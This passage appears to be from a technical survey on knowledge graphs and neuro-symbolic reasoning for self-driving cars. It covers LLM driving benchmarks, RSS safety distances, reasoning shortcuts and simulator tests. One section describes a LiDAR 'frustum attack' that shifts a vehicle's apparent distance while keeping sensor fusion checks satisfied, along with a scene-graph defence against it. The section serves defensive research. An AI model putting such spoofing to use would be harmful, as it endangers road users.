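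The usual reply is that rules apply to classes, so they also cover members that no one thought of. If the ontology lists ostriches under animals, the rule for animals applies to them. However, the detector still has to report an ostrich, or at least an animal. The person in the ostrich example recognises the bird by sight, which a graph cannot do. If the detector reports only an unknown object, the sensible default is to treat it as an obstacle, which a planner without a graph would do anyway.

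Language models can now do part of the writing. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used one to split the driving manuals and traffic codes of five countries into single rules, each linking one situation to one action, and people checked the results. A program labels each rule as permitting, requiring or forbidding an action. Two rules conflict if one requires what the other forbids, and the language model judges whether both could apply at the same place and time. Automation is most useful for this last step because 1,000 rules form 499,500 pairs.

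Ma and colleagues used the rules to write test questions, where a mistake does less harm than it would on the road. Traffic law also suits the method because it already exists as sentences that a model can split up. No traffic code lists the mass and stiffness of everything that might fall off a lorry, so for such facts the model would have to draw on its general knowledge. But a model with that knowledge could also answer questions during the drive, without a graph. The main reason to write the rule down is that people can check it beforehand, and a reasoner then applies it the same way every time.

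As a compromise, Gilpin and Ilievski suggest using symbolic reasoning only when the network is uncertain or the situation is outside its scope. This would reduce the number of rules and conflicts, but it depends on the network's estimate of its uncertainty. If a detector labeled a heavy box as a bag with 99% confidence, the system would never apply the rules.

### Properties that sensors do not measure

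No camera, LiDAR or radar measures how stiff an object is, what it weighs or what a person intends to do next. Advocates conclude that a vehicle needs stored facts about these things. Gilpin and Ilievski give the example of a skateboard in a residential neighbourhood, which, like a ball on the street, suggests that children are nearby.

The objection is that a stored fact is only as specific as the label used to retrieve it, and that label comes from sensor data. A network could therefore learn to estimate an object's stiffness directly from the same data. It might even do better, because the label "box" discards details that a camera image may show, such as cardboard bending in the wind.

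Advocates can answer that driving data rarely shows which objects are solid. Drivers avoid boxes, so recordings contain few collisions that would teach a network the difference between a full box and an empty one. Facts from other sources fill that gap, but vision-language models also learn from other sources, including large amounts of text about boxes, bags and skateboards.

Gilpin and Ilievski describe an experiment in which extra knowledge helped a language model answer unseen questions about causes in traffic. The researchers trained the model further on common-sense questions, driving questions, or both. The model trained on both did best, the unmodified model did worst, and common sense helped more than driving knowledge. The knowledge ended up inside the network, though, so the result supports adding knowledge without showing that it has to be explicit.

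### How much learned models know about driving

*Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, 2025) presents DriveQA, a set of multiple-choice questions modelled on the US written driving test. About 26,000 questions are text only and come from the driver's handbooks of all 50 states and Washington, DC. Another 448,000 have images, mostly from CARLA, and test knowledge of 220 traffic signs or of right of way at junctions.

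DriveCombo, by Ma and colleagues, is newer and harder. Its roughly 70,000 questions fall into five levels, from questions about a single rule to questions about two conflicting rules. The table shows the strongest general model on each test. Random guessing scores 25% on DriveQA's image questions and on DriveCombo.

| Test | Task | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveQA | Text questions, with handbook extracts | GPT-4o | 92% |
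| DriveQA | Traffic signs in images | GPT-4o | 94–95% |
| DriveQA | Right of way at junctions in images | GPT-4o | 51–60% |
| DriveCombo | One rule | GPT-5 pro | 87% |
| DriveCombo | Two static rules, such as signs or speed limits | GPT-5 pro | 84% |
| DriveCombo | Two rules about other road users | GPT-5 pro | 72% |
| DriveCombo | One rule of each type | GPT-5 pro | 70% |
| DriveCombo | Two conflicting rules | GPT-5 pro | 44% |

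Some of the high scores drop on harder questions. On a harder subset of DriveQA's text questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 92% to 79%. On sign questions, its score fell from 94% to 79% when the wrong answers were signs from the same category as the right one. GPT-4o also wrote the text questions, so they may favor it, although people checked them.

DriveQA also allows a comparison between giving a model explicit text and training the knowledge into it. For five smaller models, handbook extracts raised the average score by 4 to 15 percentage points. Further training on DriveQA added another 4 to 27 points, and helped more than the extracts for four of the five models. After such training, the small model Mini-InternVL rose from 42% to 87% on questions with images, but only from 57% to 69% on real photographs of signs, so part of the gain was specific to simulated images.

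Conflicts between rules are the clearest weakness. When Ma and colleagues replaced the images with written descriptions, GPT-5 pro answered only 47% of the conflict questions correctly, so vision is not the main problem. Thirty human drivers scored above 98% on a sample of questions from every level. The best model after further training reached 60%.

This finding supports using explicit rules, because a reasoner with a stored priority order applies it without exception. But demonstrating this advantage on DriveCombo would be circular. Ma and colleagues derived the correct answers from rule pairs and a priority principle, so a program with the same rules and principle would score almost perfectly as long as it recognised the scene.

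Training on DriveCombo also reduced the open-loop planning error of two models on nuScenes by 17%, which again shows a benefit from knowledge inside the network.

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a report on a driving model, criticises many question-answering tests for requiring either excessive detail, such as the exact number of pedestrians, or only a vague description of the scene. Neither kind of answer shows whether a model understands risk.

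In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) let four newer general models drive a real Toyota Corolla at low speed round a course of cones in a car park. The models saw camera frames and set the steering and speed, and the car could keep moving while they computed the next command. Each model had up to three attempts. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past the halfway point. Part of the difficulty was delay, which a knowledge graph would not remove.

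None of these tests covers how heavy or stiff an obstacle is. They show that learned models get most single traffic rules right but have trouble when rules interact. The idea that such models could replace a graph's entries for bags and boxes is still an inference from their general training.

### Can logic expose a sensor that is wrong?

A camera measures distance poorly, and an attacker can exploit this to deceive an automated vehicle. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) studies the "frustum attack", in which an attacker manipulates LiDAR data so that another vehicle appears nearer or further away along the same line of sight. The LiDAR network still recognises the shifted points as a vehicle because it is designed to recognise a shape wherever it appears.

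The attack also gets past ordinary sensor fusion. A fusion program projects the LiDAR box onto the camera image and compares it with the camera's box, usually by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A van 2 m high at 40 m looks about as tall as a lorry 4 m high at 80 m, so an attacker who moves the box back and enlarges it can keep the two boxes aligned. Hallyburton and Pajic moved objects by more than 40 m while this ratio stayed above 0.9.

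Their defence compares relations between objects instead of single boxes. It works as follows:

1. A large pretrained model receives the camera image with the instruction "Build a scene graph from this image". It returns triples such as "van – in front of – truck".
2. A detector finds boxes in the LiDAR data, and geometric rules compute the same types of relation from them.
3. A program matches the objects in the two graphs and looks for relations that differ.

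The CARLA scene that they describe in detail has a car nearby, a van and a bicycle at middle distance, and a truck further away. The two graphs agree on the original data. After the attack moves the van back, the graphs give different relations between the van and the truck, and the program flags the conflict.

Hallyburton and Pajic tested part of their proposal in what they call a feasibility study. A few worked cases show that the method can expose an attack, but not how often it would miss one or raise a false alarm. They caution that noisy data can produce incomplete graphs and wrong conclusions, and that the pretrained model needs too much computing power for use in a vehicle. They also propose checking each sensor's graph against stored knowledge about physics and common sense. They leave the knowledge-graph version of this check to future work, although it is the part most relevant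 to the case for a knowledge graph.

Even a working check would miss some attacks, because relations such as "in front of" and "near" are coarse. If the van stands 30 m away and the truck 60 m away, an attacker could move the van back by 10 m without changing their order. The useful depth information comes from the pretrained model, which infers it from the whole image. A network trained to estimate distance from camera images might catch the same attack by comparing numbers, so a direct comparison would be needed to show whether the symbols add anything.

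Detecting a conflict between two sensors also does not show which one is faulty. If the vehicle always trusted the nearer position, an attacker could make a distant van seem close and force hard braking. Radar measures distance independently and could break the tie, but a conventional fusion program could use radar the same way.

### Decisions that people can trace

Ian Horrocks, a professor of computer science at the University of Oxford, argues for inspection in a 2026 TechRadar opinion article, *Self-driving cars aren’t the challenge*. He holds that automated vehicles already perceive well, and that the bottleneck is proving that they decide safely and lawfully. Such proof becomes pressing at Level 4 automation, where he says legal liability shifts from the human driver to the manufacturer. He cites reports from London of an automated vehicle that entered a taped-off crime scene and of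 repeated turns into a no-through road.

His remedy is a supervisory layer. Machine learning would continue to handle perception, and a reasoner would check each manoeuvre against traffic law before the vehicle carried it out. Engineers could trace a decision back to the rules behind it and adapt the vehicle to another country by changing the rules, without retraining the networks.

Horrocks has a commercial interest in this conclusion. He co-founded Oxford Semantic Technologies, which sells a reasoning engine called RDFox, and its *RDFox Mantix Workshop* web page lists autonomous vehicles among RDFox's uses. According to *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving* (Larkin, 2026), the company is working with Ignite by FORVIA HELLA on machine-readable traffic laws. The article presents no test of Horrocks's argument, though his interest does not make it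 wrong.

The main objection, as in the bag example, is that a traceable decision can rest on a false fact. If the detector misses the tape around the crime scene, every rule allows the car to proceed and the derivation contains no error. Formal guarantees for such systems also hold only if the facts are right.

After the event, the trace also shows engineers what to repair. If the graph contains no tape, they need a better detector. If it contains the tape but no rule mentions tape, they need a new rule. If the rule fired and another rule overrode it, they need to change the priorities. An end-to-end model has fewer intermediate steps that they can inspect.

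However, a supervisory layer's trace shows only why the system permitted a manoeuvre, not why the network proposed it. If the network chooses the most dangerous of three lawful options, the trace will show only that the option was lawful. Horrocks's promise of a vehicle that can justify its actions would hold fully only if the reasoner also chose among the permitted manoeuvres.

### The case for learning alone

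The most prominent opponent of explicit rules is Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work. KOCPC's *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving?* (2025) summarises his talk on the subject at the International Conference on Computer Vision, and qwagrox's *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* quotes at length from a post in which he explains his view. Alex Kendall, the head of the British company Wayve, agrees. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he maintains that one large network beats hand-engineered systems and can adapt to new cities within weeks. Both men have as much commercial interest in their position as Horrocks has in his.

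Elluswamy's best argument is that "codifying human values is incredibly difficult". His example is a car that has to drive through a large puddle or enter the oncoming lane. Entering that lane is usually dangerous, but here the driver can see far enough to know that nothing is coming. He thinks a person looking at the scene can make this trade-off easily, but that it is hard to program. In another example, from Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, a car has to judge whether animals want to cross the road. A network trained on human driving would learn such judgements from how people drove.

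Part of the puddle decision is easy to write down. If passing the puddle takes 5 s at 10 m/s, the vehicle covers 50 m. An oncoming car at 14 m/s covers 70 m in the same time, so the oncoming lane has to be visibly clear for 120 m. Someone still has to choose how deep the puddle must be to justify the detour and how much extra margin to leave, and the next scene will need different values. Morignot and Nashashibi's rule for crossing a continuous line also needed a chosen value, for how long the car must wait first.

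Elluswamy adds that joint training improves every part of the system, that learning scales to the long tail, and that a single network takes a predictable time to compute. The reasoners in the intersection systems, by contrast, became slower as the ontology grew. He also invokes the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods that exploit more computing power have tended to overtake methods built on human knowledge.

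He concedes the point about inspection, recalling in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that Tesla used an explicit, modular design because it was "so much easier to debug". Tesla gave it up anyway, so he and Horrocks disagree mainly about how much ease of debugging matters.

The blogger qwagrox, who favours hybrids, replies that such networks learn correlations. A model may learn to brake whenever the brake lights ahead come on, even though the reason for braking was a red traffic light. One that has learned to steer round dark, reflective patches might also swerve for a sheet of black plastic. The plastic example is weaker than it seems, because a hybrid whose detector mistook the sheet for a puddle would swerve too. The blogger recommends separate modules containing networks, with symbolic reasoning between perception and decision,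 but reports no experiment.

Tesla addresses rare events with more data and with neural simulation, in which a trained network generates driving scenes. Simulation could supply the examples a fleet misses when there are a million kinds of rare event. But to teach a car which obstacles are acceptable to hit, a simulated box has to behave like a real one in a collision. The simulator therefore needs the facts about mass and stiffness that a knowledge graph would store, and it has to get them from a source other than ordinary driving.

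## What formal results allow and rule out

The kind of proof Horrocks asks for covers every case that meets its assumptions, which no road test can do. A proof about a knowledge layer nearly always assumes that the facts the layer receives from perception are true.

### Rules that every output obeys

The simplest guarantee concerns consistency with logical rules. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, wrote 243 such rules for a dataset of 22 driving videos. Every road user and traffic light in the videos has a box with some of 41 labels for what it is, what it does and where it is. Most rules forbid two labels from appearing together on the same box. For instance, a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) quotes another rule, that a traffic light cannot turn left. The rules allow about 5 million of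 the roughly 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

Six detectors trained without the rules broke at least one of them in more than 90% of their predictions. This figure probably overstates the problem, because many of the violations may come from boxes with no reported label. One rule requires an agent for every box, and another requires a location for every box that is not a traffic light. A detector that is too unsure to report any label for a box breaks exactly these two rules, and the average prediction broke about two. Still, all six detectors reported some traffic lights as both red and green.

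Giunchiglia and colleagues penalized broken rules during training, which improved most detectors' scores but did not significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke a rule. They also added a repair step after detection, in which a solver finds the smallest change to the labels that satisfies all 243 rules. The repaired output always complies, however poor the detector is.

A repaired output can still be false. Suppose the detector labels a pedestrian who is crossing the road as "car" and "crossing". One rule requires anything crossing to be a pedestrian or a cyclist. The solver can delete "crossing", which takes one change, or replace "car" with "pedestrian", which takes two. If it minimises the number of changes, it deletes the correct label, "crossing", and leaves the pedestrian labelled as a car.

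The measurements fit this. Repair with the fewest label changes lowered the detection score of all six detectors. A version that favored changing labels the detector often gets wrong raised the scores by 0 to 0.18 points on a 100-point scale, from starting values of about 28 to 31. Compliance rose to 100%, but accuracy hardly changed. Combining the training penalty with repair raised scores more, but the best detector still gained only about one point, from 30.78 to 31.81.

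The rules also have to fit the data. Giunchiglia and colleagues dropped the rule that nothing can move towards and away from the vehicle at the same time, because some human labels violated it.

### Shields and safe distances

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, can use a similar device called a shield. This second program checks each action the learner proposes and blocks any that would make a collision unavoidable.

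Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 20 m ahead, and its brakes deliver 4 m/s². At speed v it needs v² ÷ 8 metres to stop. Every half second, the learner chooses to accelerate at 3 m/s², hold its speed or brake. The shield works out where each choice would leave the vehicle:

| Action for 0.5 s | Gap afterwards | Speed afterwards | Needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
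| Accelerate | 14.6 m | 11.5 m/s | 16.5 m | Blocks |
| Hold speed | 15.0 m | 10.0 m/s | 12.5 m | Allows |
| Brake | 15.5 m | 8.0 m/s | 8.0 m | Allows |

If the vehicle can stop in time now, braking keeps it able to stop, because the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. The shield can therefore always allow at least one action, and every action it allows leaves the vehicle able to stop. This proves that the vehicle never hits the obstacle, however poorly the learner performs.

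The proof assumes that the measured gap is correct, that the obstacle stays still and that the brakes deliver 4 m/s². If the detector misses the obstacle, the shield has no gap to check and allows every action.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, applies the same reasoning to traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. For a stationary obstacle, the RSS distance is the gap at which the vehicle can still stop even if it accelerates as hard as allowed before it responds. With speed v, response time ρ, acceleration a and braking b, it is

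d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ (2b)

The first two terms are the distance covered during the response time, and the last is the braking distance from the higher speed. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s², this gives

6.94 + 0.38 + 29.60 = 36.9 m

If the car ahead is moving, the formula subtracts that car's shortest braking distance. When both cars travel at 50 km/h and the one ahead can brake at no more than 8 m/s², the required gap falls to 24.9 m. The guarantee does not cover a car ahead that stops faster, for example because it hits a wall.

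*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes RSS as a way to break safety down into conditions that a program can check, and stresses that the rules come with a mathematical proof of collision avoidance. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion, to prove that a car following RSS along its lane avoids collisions. The paper's method of compiling the model into Python code preserves the proof. The proof covers only motion along the lane, so it does not apply to steering round an obstacle.

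According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), the rules would lead to zero accidents if all cars followed them. A car that keeps its distance can still be hit by another car that breaks the rules.

Nor do the guarantees survive a measurement error of ordinary size. Suppose the vehicle keeps exactly the 36.9 m that RSS demands, but the obstacle is 3 m nearer than the sensors indicate. In the worst case, the vehicle runs out of road 3 m too early and hits the obstacle at

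√(2 × 4 × 3) = 4.9 m/s, or about 18 km/h

A system can add a margin for such errors, but someone has to choose its size from data about the sensors.

The RSS formula does not require a knowledge graph, but stored facts could supply two of its inputs, the available braking and whether an object counts as an obstacle at all, as with the plastic bag. If a graph records that ice halves the grip, so the vehicle can brake at only 2 m/s², the required distance rises from 36.9 m to 66.5 m. Unlike the bag rule, this fact makes the vehicle more cautious, so applying it by mistake delays the vehicle instead of causing a crash.

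### When a rule needs several facts

A rule that needs many facts is more exposed to perception errors than a rule that needs one. A rule for changing lanes might need four: the object is an obstacle, it is in the vehicle's lane, the next lane runs in the same direction, and that lane is clear. If each fact is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right in

0.95⁴ = 0.81

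of cases. With ten facts, the figure is 60%. To have all four right 99% of the time, each would have to be right 99.75% of the time.

When all four facts must hold, independent errors are close to the worst case. All four hold 80% of the time if the errors never coincide, about 81% if they are independent, and 95% if they always coincide, for example because fog causes all of them. For redundant sensors, shared errors are worse than independent ones. If three sensors each miss 5% of obstacles, all three miss the same obstacle about once in 8,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in 20 if they always fail together.

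The 81% is also not the share of correct decisions, because some factual errors, such as a detector mistaking a box for a crate, don't change the action.

Probabilistic logic reduces the damage by keeping the detector's uncertainty until the end. A system of this type, such as DeepProbLog, adds up the probabilities of all combinations of facts that lead to an action. Take the rule that the vehicle must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, with a probability of 0.3 for the pedestrian and 0.4 for the light. A program that accepts only facts above 0.5 drops both and drives on. Probabilistic logic computes

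- pedestrian and red light: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12
- pedestrian only: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
- red light only: 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28

and gets a probability of 0.58 that the vehicle must stop. The result is only as good as the two inputs, so it needs a calibrated detector, just as the threshold in the bag example did.

The multiplication also assumes that, given the image, the two facts are independent. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, show with a traffic light what can go wrong. Suppose low sun washes out the lamps, and a network gives red and green a probability of 0.5 each. Multiplying them puts 25% on both being lit, which a rule forbids. Training with the rule minimises

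−log(1 − p(red) × p(green))

and this reaches its lowest value only if one of the two probabilities is zero. The network therefore learns to be certain that one of the lamps is off, although the image gives no reason to choose. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that the same bias towards certainty arises for logical rules in general.

A model with a separate probability for every combination of facts could put 50% on "only red" and 50% on "only green". But the model would grow quickly, because the number of combinations doubles with every added fact, as it does in Markov logic.

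*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) disputes how much the independence assumption matters. In its traffic-light experiment, a network that treated the lamps as independent learned the right state for each of the four configurations. The theorem concerns what such a network can express when images are unclear, which is the case that matters for obstacle avoidance. The two results are therefore compatible if the experiment's images showed clearly which lamps were lit.

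### Reasoning shortcuts

The errors described so far are occasional mistakes by a detector that has learned the right concepts. A hybrid can also learn the wrong concepts and still obey every rule. This can happen when developers train it only on the correct actions and leave the network to work out the intermediate facts.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) give the standard definition of a reasoning shortcut in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. A reasoning shortcut assigns concepts to images in a way that fits the training labels as well as any model can, but differs from the true concepts. More training on the same kind of data cannot remove it because the training score is already at its maximum.

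One example uses the rule that a vehicle must stop for pedestrians and red lights. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light always gets the correct action, "stop". If the same network is later used in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will ignore pedestrians too.

Marconato and colleagues also show how to count the shortcuts, and the table counts them for the small example. A "reading" is the network's output, which can be a pedestrian, a red light, both or neither.

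| What is there | Readings that give the correct action | Readings that also do so under the ambulance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian | 3 | 2 |
| Red light | 3 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 2 |
| Ways to combine them | 27 | 4 |

With the ordinary rule alone, 27 ways of interpreting the images produce perfect actions, and only one of them is right. Training on the ambulance task as well cuts the number to four. The network's design also matters. If separate parts detect pedestrians and red lights, and neither has access to the other's evidence, only the correct interpretation is left.

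Shortcuts are harder to remove in larger problems. Marconato and colleagues trained networks to add handwritten digits. Separating the digits removed all the shortcuts when the training data covered all 100 possible pairs of digits, but the shortcuts returned when it covered only 16.

Another kind of shortcut is to satisfy "if P, then Q" by never reporting P, as Takemura and Inoue (2026) point out in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*. For example, a network that never reports pedestrians satisfies every rule that begins "if there is a pedestrian".

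#### Experiments on driving images

The main test on real images is BDD-OIA, a set of about 23,000 dashcam pictures. For each picture, a model must predict which of four actions are possible (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right). Human annotators also labeled 21 concepts, such as "red light" and "road clear". The experiments score actions and concepts separately by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found, on a scale from 0 to 100.

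Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on the actions alone, and it scored 71.4 on actions but only 39.4 on concepts. When they also trained it on the annotated concepts, the concept score rose to 60.5 and the action score fell to 68.2. Choosing between the two models by action score alone would therefore have favored the one with the lower concept score.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) describes rsbench, which includes SDD-OIA, a set of computer-generated traffic scenes with the same actions and concepts. These scenes make it possible to test the ambulance case. The test kept the concepts but changed the rules to let a vehicle in an emergency cross a red light.

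| Model | Actions | Concepts | Actions after the rule change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (hybrid) | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks (hybrid) | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck (learned link from concepts to actions) | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Plain network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Network using CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text | 90 | 43 | 81 |

Both hybrids had poor concepts and performed worse when the rules changed, as the theory predicts. Their performance fell less than the plain network's, so the rules did help. But the CLIP network, which has no rules, did better than both hybrids before and after the change. In this test, broad pretraining helped more than explicit logic. The concept scores for the two networks without explicit concepts are less certain, because Bortolotti and colleagues had to extract the concepts from the networks' internal state.

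#### Remedies

Annotating the concepts is the most reliable remedy, but researchers have looked for remedies that need fewer labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let the network compare each new image with a few labelled examples of each concept. In a digit task, one labelled image per concept raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 4 to 96. On BDD-OIA, 126 labelled images raised it only from 8 to 16.

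van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, pursue a more modest aim. Their model drops the independence assumption so that it can spread its belief over all the concepts that fit, and thus signal that it does not know which is right. They compared it with BEARS, an ensemble of hybrids built for the same purpose. The calibration error in the table measures how far the stated confidence in the concepts is from the actual hit rate, so lower is better.

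| BDD-OIA, all from the same experiment | Actions | Concepts | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 63.7 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| BEARS | 60.8 | 19.3 | 16.0 |
| Diffusion model | 61.7 | 18.5 | 18.9 |

Both remedies more than halved the calibration error but lowered the action score by two or three points. Better calibration is useful for a vehicle because its planner can slow down when the concepts are uncertain. The concepts are still mostly wrong, however. DeepProbLog's concept score on this dataset is 39.4, 10.4 or 8, depending on the experiment, so scores can be meaningfully compared only within the same experiment.

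Takemura and Inoue link each network output directly to one logical fact, which reduced shortcuts on digit tasks, though they did not test it on driving. Concept accuracy can stay low even with annotation. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026), training a vision-language model on the concept labels of SDD-OIA raised its concept accuracy from 0% to 37%, and to 32% on scenes unlike those in training. In the same paper, deliberately adding errors to the concepts also lowered the accuracy of the final answers.

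Developers could also check a rule set for shortcuts before training. The rsbench suite includes a program that counts them for a given set of rules and examples, although BDD-OIA does not meet the program's assumptions. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a rule set is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every rule set. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. Small rule sets are still feasible to analyze, but a graph with thousands of classes might not be.

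The usual chain of detector, knowledge graph and planner largely avoids this problem because the detector learns from human-labelled boxes, which fix its concepts in advance. The risk returns for properties that nobody labels. If a network learns "stiff" only from what drivers did, the concept may come to cover everything that drivers steer round, including puddles and dead animals. A reasoner would then apply its facts about stiff objects to them.

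Shortcuts also weaken the case for inspection. A trace that reads "red light, therefore stop" looks correct to an engineer even if the network labeled a pedestrian as a red light. The engineer can find the error only by comparing the trace with the image.

### The cost of reasoning

Reasoning in full OWL 2, the current version of OWL, is among the harder problems that a computer can solve at all. Checking an ontology for contradictions is complete for a class called N2EXPTIME. In the worst case, even an idealised machine that always guesses right may need a number of steps that grows like

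2^(2ⁿ)

with the size n of the ontology. At n = 5 this is about 4 billion, and at n = 6 it is about 18 billion billion. Adding unrestricted SWRL rules makes the problem undecidable, which means that no program can answer every case. Most reasoners therefore apply the rules only to objects that the graph names.

The OWL 2 standard defines three lighter versions of the language, called profiles, which leave out some features so that basic tasks such as finding an object's classes take polynomial time. The table compares them on two statements from the earlier examples.

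| Version | Worst case for basic reasoning | "Wherever there is a ball, some child is nearby" | "This object is a bag or a box" as a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWL 2 DL (full) | Doubly exponential or worse | Yes | Yes |
| OWL 2 EL | Polynomial | Yes | No |
| OWL 2 QL | Polynomial | Yes | No |
| OWL 2 RL | Polynomial | No | No |

RL suits rules about objects that the detector has found, and ordinary rule engines can run it. It cannot conclude that an unseen child exists, which the ball example requires. EL can, and it handles very large class hierarchies, so it would suit a long list of rare objects. None of the three can conclude that an object is one of two things without identifying which.

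Worst cases need not occur in practice. The repair step in ROAD-R solves an NP-complete problem, yet the solver took at most about a millisecond for 41 labels and 243 rules. The longest delay that occurs is what matters for a vehicle, and the problem's complexity class does not determine it. A small, fixed set of rules makes this delay easier to measure.

The RSS formula translates delay into distance. Raising the response time from 0.5 s to 1.5 s in the example gives

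20.83 + 3.38 + 42.27 = 66.5 m

An extra second of processing therefore adds 29.6 m to the stopping distance, as much as ice that halves braking force would. The box in the earlier example was 45 m ahead, beyond the shorter distance but well within the longer one.

Smaller delays also lengthen the RSS distance. The 71 ms of Armand and colleagues' reasoner adds 1.9 m, and the 150 ms of Zhao and colleagues adds 4.1 m. Both are about double the distance the car travels in that time, because the formula assumes that the car may accelerate during the delay and then have to brake from a higher speed.

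These delays apply only if braking has to wait for the reasoner. A safer design treats every object in the vehicle's lane as an obstacle until the graph establishes that it is harmless. A slow reasoner then causes some unnecessary braking for bags but does not delay braking for boxes. This design also limits the graph's benefit, because the graph can never make the vehicle brake earlier than it would without one.

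### Missing facts

OWL treats a missing fact as unknown, which is called the open-world assumption. Databases and answer set programs make the closed-world assumption, which treats a missing fact as false, and so does ROAD-R. If a detector gives a light a score of 0.49 for "red" and the threshold is 0.5, the rules treat the light as "not red".

How a system treats missing facts matters little for a store of standing facts. If a graph has no statement about the stiffness of a sofa, a program can ask for help or assume the worst. The treatment matters more for the current scene, because the list of detected objects is never complete.

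"No pedestrian reported" can mean very different things. Suppose a pedestrian is about to step out at one crossing in 100, and the detector finds 95% of the pedestrians in view. If it reports nobody at a crossing in full view, the chance that a pedestrian is there falls to

(0.01 × 0.05) ÷ (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99) = 0.0005

or about one in 2,000. If a parked van hides the pavement, the detector cannot find anyone there, and the chance stays at one in 100. The graph looks the same in both cases, since neither contains a pedestrian.

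Neither closed-world nor open-world reasoning distinguishes a clear crossing from a hidden one. A closed-world program infers in both cases that nobody is there, and the vehicle keeps driving at 50 km/h. An open-world reasoner infers nothing in either case, so if a rule lets the vehicle proceed only when the crossing is known to be empty, the vehicle never proceeds.

The missing piece is a fact about the sensors. If the graph contains "pavement section 3 – is visible to – LiDAR", a rule can treat the absence of a pedestrian as evidence where the view is clear and as unknown elsewhere. The vehicle can then choose a speed at which it could stop for someone it has not yet detected. Suppose the van stands 15 m ahead. With a response time of 0.5 s at constant speed and braking at 4 m/s², the highest speed v that allows a stop within 15 m satisfies

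0.5v + v² ÷ 8 = 15

which gives 9.1 m/s, or 33 km/h. An open view would let the vehicle keep its speed, and it would still accept the remaining risk of one in 2,000.

This use of a graph does not require recognising a rare object, but it needs the perception system to report which areas it can see. Detectors usually output a list of boxes with labels and confidence values, which does not show which areas were visible.

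## Simulator experiments on obstacles: plastic bags, chairs and a garden gnome

The proofs in the previous section take the facts about the road as given. Experiments can test those facts, and a simulator lets researchers do this without crashing real cars. Ayush Bheemaiah and Seungyong Yang presented *Knowledge Graphs as World Models for Semantic Material-Aware Obstacle Handling* at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. The paper tests the bag-or-box idea more directly than any other study, and its most informative result is a collision with a garden gnome.

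### Fifteen objects in CARLA

Bheemaiah and Yang put 15 kinds of static object in the path of a simulated car. They tested each object in two situations, with the next lane free and with other vehicles blocking it. They compared CARLA's default autopilot with a system that switched the autopilot off when an obstacle appeared and used a knowledge graph to choose between changing lanes, braking hard and driving on.

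The graph takes an object's name and size, looks up the material properties stored for that name, and derives the expected impulse in a collision and the risk to the tyres and underside. The plastic chair has a low expected impulse, but its edges could puncture a tyre, so the car changes lanes if the next lane is free. Otherwise it brakes, on the assumption that no vehicle is close behind.

The table groups the objects that had the same results.

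| Object | Lane blocked, autopilot | Lane blocked, graph | Lane free, autopilot | Lane free, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone, box, shopping bag, shopping trolley | Collide/stop | Collide/stop | Lane change | Lane change |
| Plastic chair, shopping cart | Collide/stop | Emergency braking | Lane change | Lane change |
| Plastic bag | Collide/stop | Collide/stop | Lane change | Collide/stop |
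| Trash can, watering can | Collide/stop | Collide/stop | Collide/stop | Lane change |
| Gnome, cola can, creased box, three kinds of garbage | Collide/stop | Collide/stop | Collide/stop | Collide/stop |
| **Emergency braking or lane changes, out of 15** | **0** | **2** | **7** | **8** |

The graph changed the outcome in 5 of the 30 combinations of object and situation. When the next lane was free, the autopilot swerved round the plastic bag, while the car with the graph drove over it, as intended.

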